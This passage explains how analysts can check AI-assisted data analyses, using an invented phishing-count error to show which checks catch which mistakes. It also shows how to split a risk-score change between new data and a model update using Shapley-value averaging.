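Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of checking in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* They gave 22 analysts a tool that showed AI-generated analyses with plain-language explanations, code, charts and interactive data tables. The analysts checked both the AI's steps and the resulting data, and their approaches varied with their backgrounds in programming and analysis. The study was qualitative, so it does not establish which approach catches the most errors.

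An invented example shows why the method matters. A company recorded 400 phishing incidents last year and 400 this year. A manager asks an AI assistant whether the problem is getting worse. The assistant combines this year's list of incidents with the staff list to add departments. Sixty of the incidents came from people who belong to two departments, so those incidents now appear twice. The assistant counts 460 and reports a 15% rise.

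The AI system might explain, "I matched each incident to the reporter's department and compared the total with last year's." The code does exactly that, and a programmer might approve it unless she knew that some people have two departments, which makes the match count their incidents twice. Anyone who compared the number of rows before and after the match would see it rise from 400 to 460.

The table extends the example to three other mistakes.

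| Mistake | Description of the procedure | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some incidents counted twice | Looks correct | Looks correct unless the reader knows the staff list | 400 rows become 460 |
| Contractors left out | Visible if the assistant mentions it | Visible | Visible if she looks for a contractor |
| Text says "median", code calculates the mean | Looks correct | Visible | Visible if she recalculates the figure |
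| Reporting system down for a week | Looks correct | Looks correct | Seven days with no incidents |

The description is most useful for catching a bad choice of method. A manager who reads that the assistant excluded contractors can object without opening a spreadsheet. The description is much less useful when a reasonable method fails because of something in the data. The AI system may not have detected the double departments either, in which case an honest account of its reasoning could not have mentioned them.

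A person can inspect data without reading all of it. If the manager picked 10 of the 400 incidents at random and searched for each in the combined table, she would have about an 80% chance of finding at least one duplicate. She could also compare the total with the help desk's own count. Neither check requires her to understand the code, and both fit Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps when it lets a person verify the answer.

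A small sample will usually miss a rare mistake, however. If only 4 of the 400 incidents appeared twice, ten random checks would find one about 10% of the time. Comparing the row counts would still reveal the problem, because 400 would have become 404. For large data, a good assistant would show these totals after every step, along with a few records the expert can recognise. If the question was ambiguous, she would still need to read the description first to check that the assistant had counted the right thing.

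### Separating a change in the data from a change in the model

A change in method caused the false rise in phishing. Updating a model can also create the appearance of a real-world change, as with the EPSS scores for software flaws on 15 June.

Suppose a company uses a model to score the risk that an attacker controls a supplier's account. On Monday the score is 0.31. Overnight, new records arrive and the developers install a new version of the model. On Tuesday the score is 0.74. An engineer can run both versions on both sets of data to find out how much each change contributed.

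| | Monday's data | Tuesday's data |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| New model | 0.45 | 0.74 |

The total rise is 0.43. If the engineer changes the data first, the score goes from 0.31 to 0.52 and then to 0.74, so the data account for 0.21 and the model for 0.22. If she changes the model first, it goes from 0.31 to 0.45 and then to 0.74, so the model accounts for 0.14 and the data for 0.29.

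| Order of changes | Data | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Data first | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Model first | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Neither order is more correct. The new data alone would have raised the score by 0.21 and the new model alone by 0.14. The remaining 0.08 appears only when both change, which might happen if Tuesday's records include a login from a new country and the new model gives such logins more weight. That 0.08 is counted toward whichever change is made second.

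The average splits it equally. This average is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among its contributors. SHAP, one of the techniques Hughes and colleagues mention for explaining AI outputs, uses the same idea to divide an output among the facts that went into it. Here the engineer uses it to divide a change between its two causes. The average is a fair convention, but telling an analyst that the data "caused" exactly 0.25 of the rise would be misleading.

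#### Why the model's share should come first

If the analyst first sees "risk up from 0.31 to 0.74", she will ask what the supplier did overnight, and in a large set of records she can probably find something that seems to explain the rise. For example, the supplier's account may have logged in at 03:00, as it does every month when the supplier closes its books, and she may now take this for the start of an attack. By the time she reads the note about the new model further down the page, she would already half believe that explanation.

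Hughes and colleagues describe a similar risk, anchoring bias, in which people depend too heavily on the first information they receive. In their example, an early AI-based warning of an imminent attack continues to influence decision-makers even after human analysis suggests a lower risk. This is an illustration, not an experiment on model updates, but it is a good reason to mention the update before the rise.

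The order also affects how large an event she looks for. Translated directly into the Probability Yardstick's terms, the score has gone from "unlikely" to "likely", skipping "a realistic possibility". But the new model would have given 0.45 on Monday, which is already a realistic possibility. A useful notice might read:

"We installed a new model last night. It would have scored this account 0.45 yesterday. With today's data, it scores 0.74."

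The notice leaves out the average because the analyst wants to know whether something has happened, and for that she should compare two scores from the same model. The new data raises the estimated likelihood of an attack by 0.29 under the new model and by 0.21 under the old one, so she has good reason to investigate. If the new model had already given 0.74 on Monday's data, she would have had no such sign of an overnight event.

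She shouldn't subtract the model's share and treat the risk as 0.56. As with the EPSS scores, the better model's figure is still her best estimate, and the account may have needed attention on Monday.

The share attributed to the data doesn't necessarily reflect a new event either. The company might have connected another office's logs, so that logins from March first appeared on Tuesday. To separate new events from old ones that have just arrived, the engineer would treat them as two changes, making three changes with the model's. That requires eight runs instead of four and averaging over six possible orders. For most scores this would be excessive, and showing the date of each important record would be enough.

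All of this depends on keeping the old model and data. A company that rents a language model may lose access to the old version when the supplier retires it, so it should run both versions on the same cases before switching. It can't simply refuse updates, because models also get worse without them. Hughes and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which machine-learning models degraded over time in 91% of cases. Outside users, such as those who rely on EPSS, may be unable to compare versions.

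If the update affects thousands of scores, the company can rescore Monday's data with the new model, tell the analyst once that it has done so, and use the results as the new baseline. Its usual alerts would then flag only the accounts whose scores rose because of Tuesday's data.
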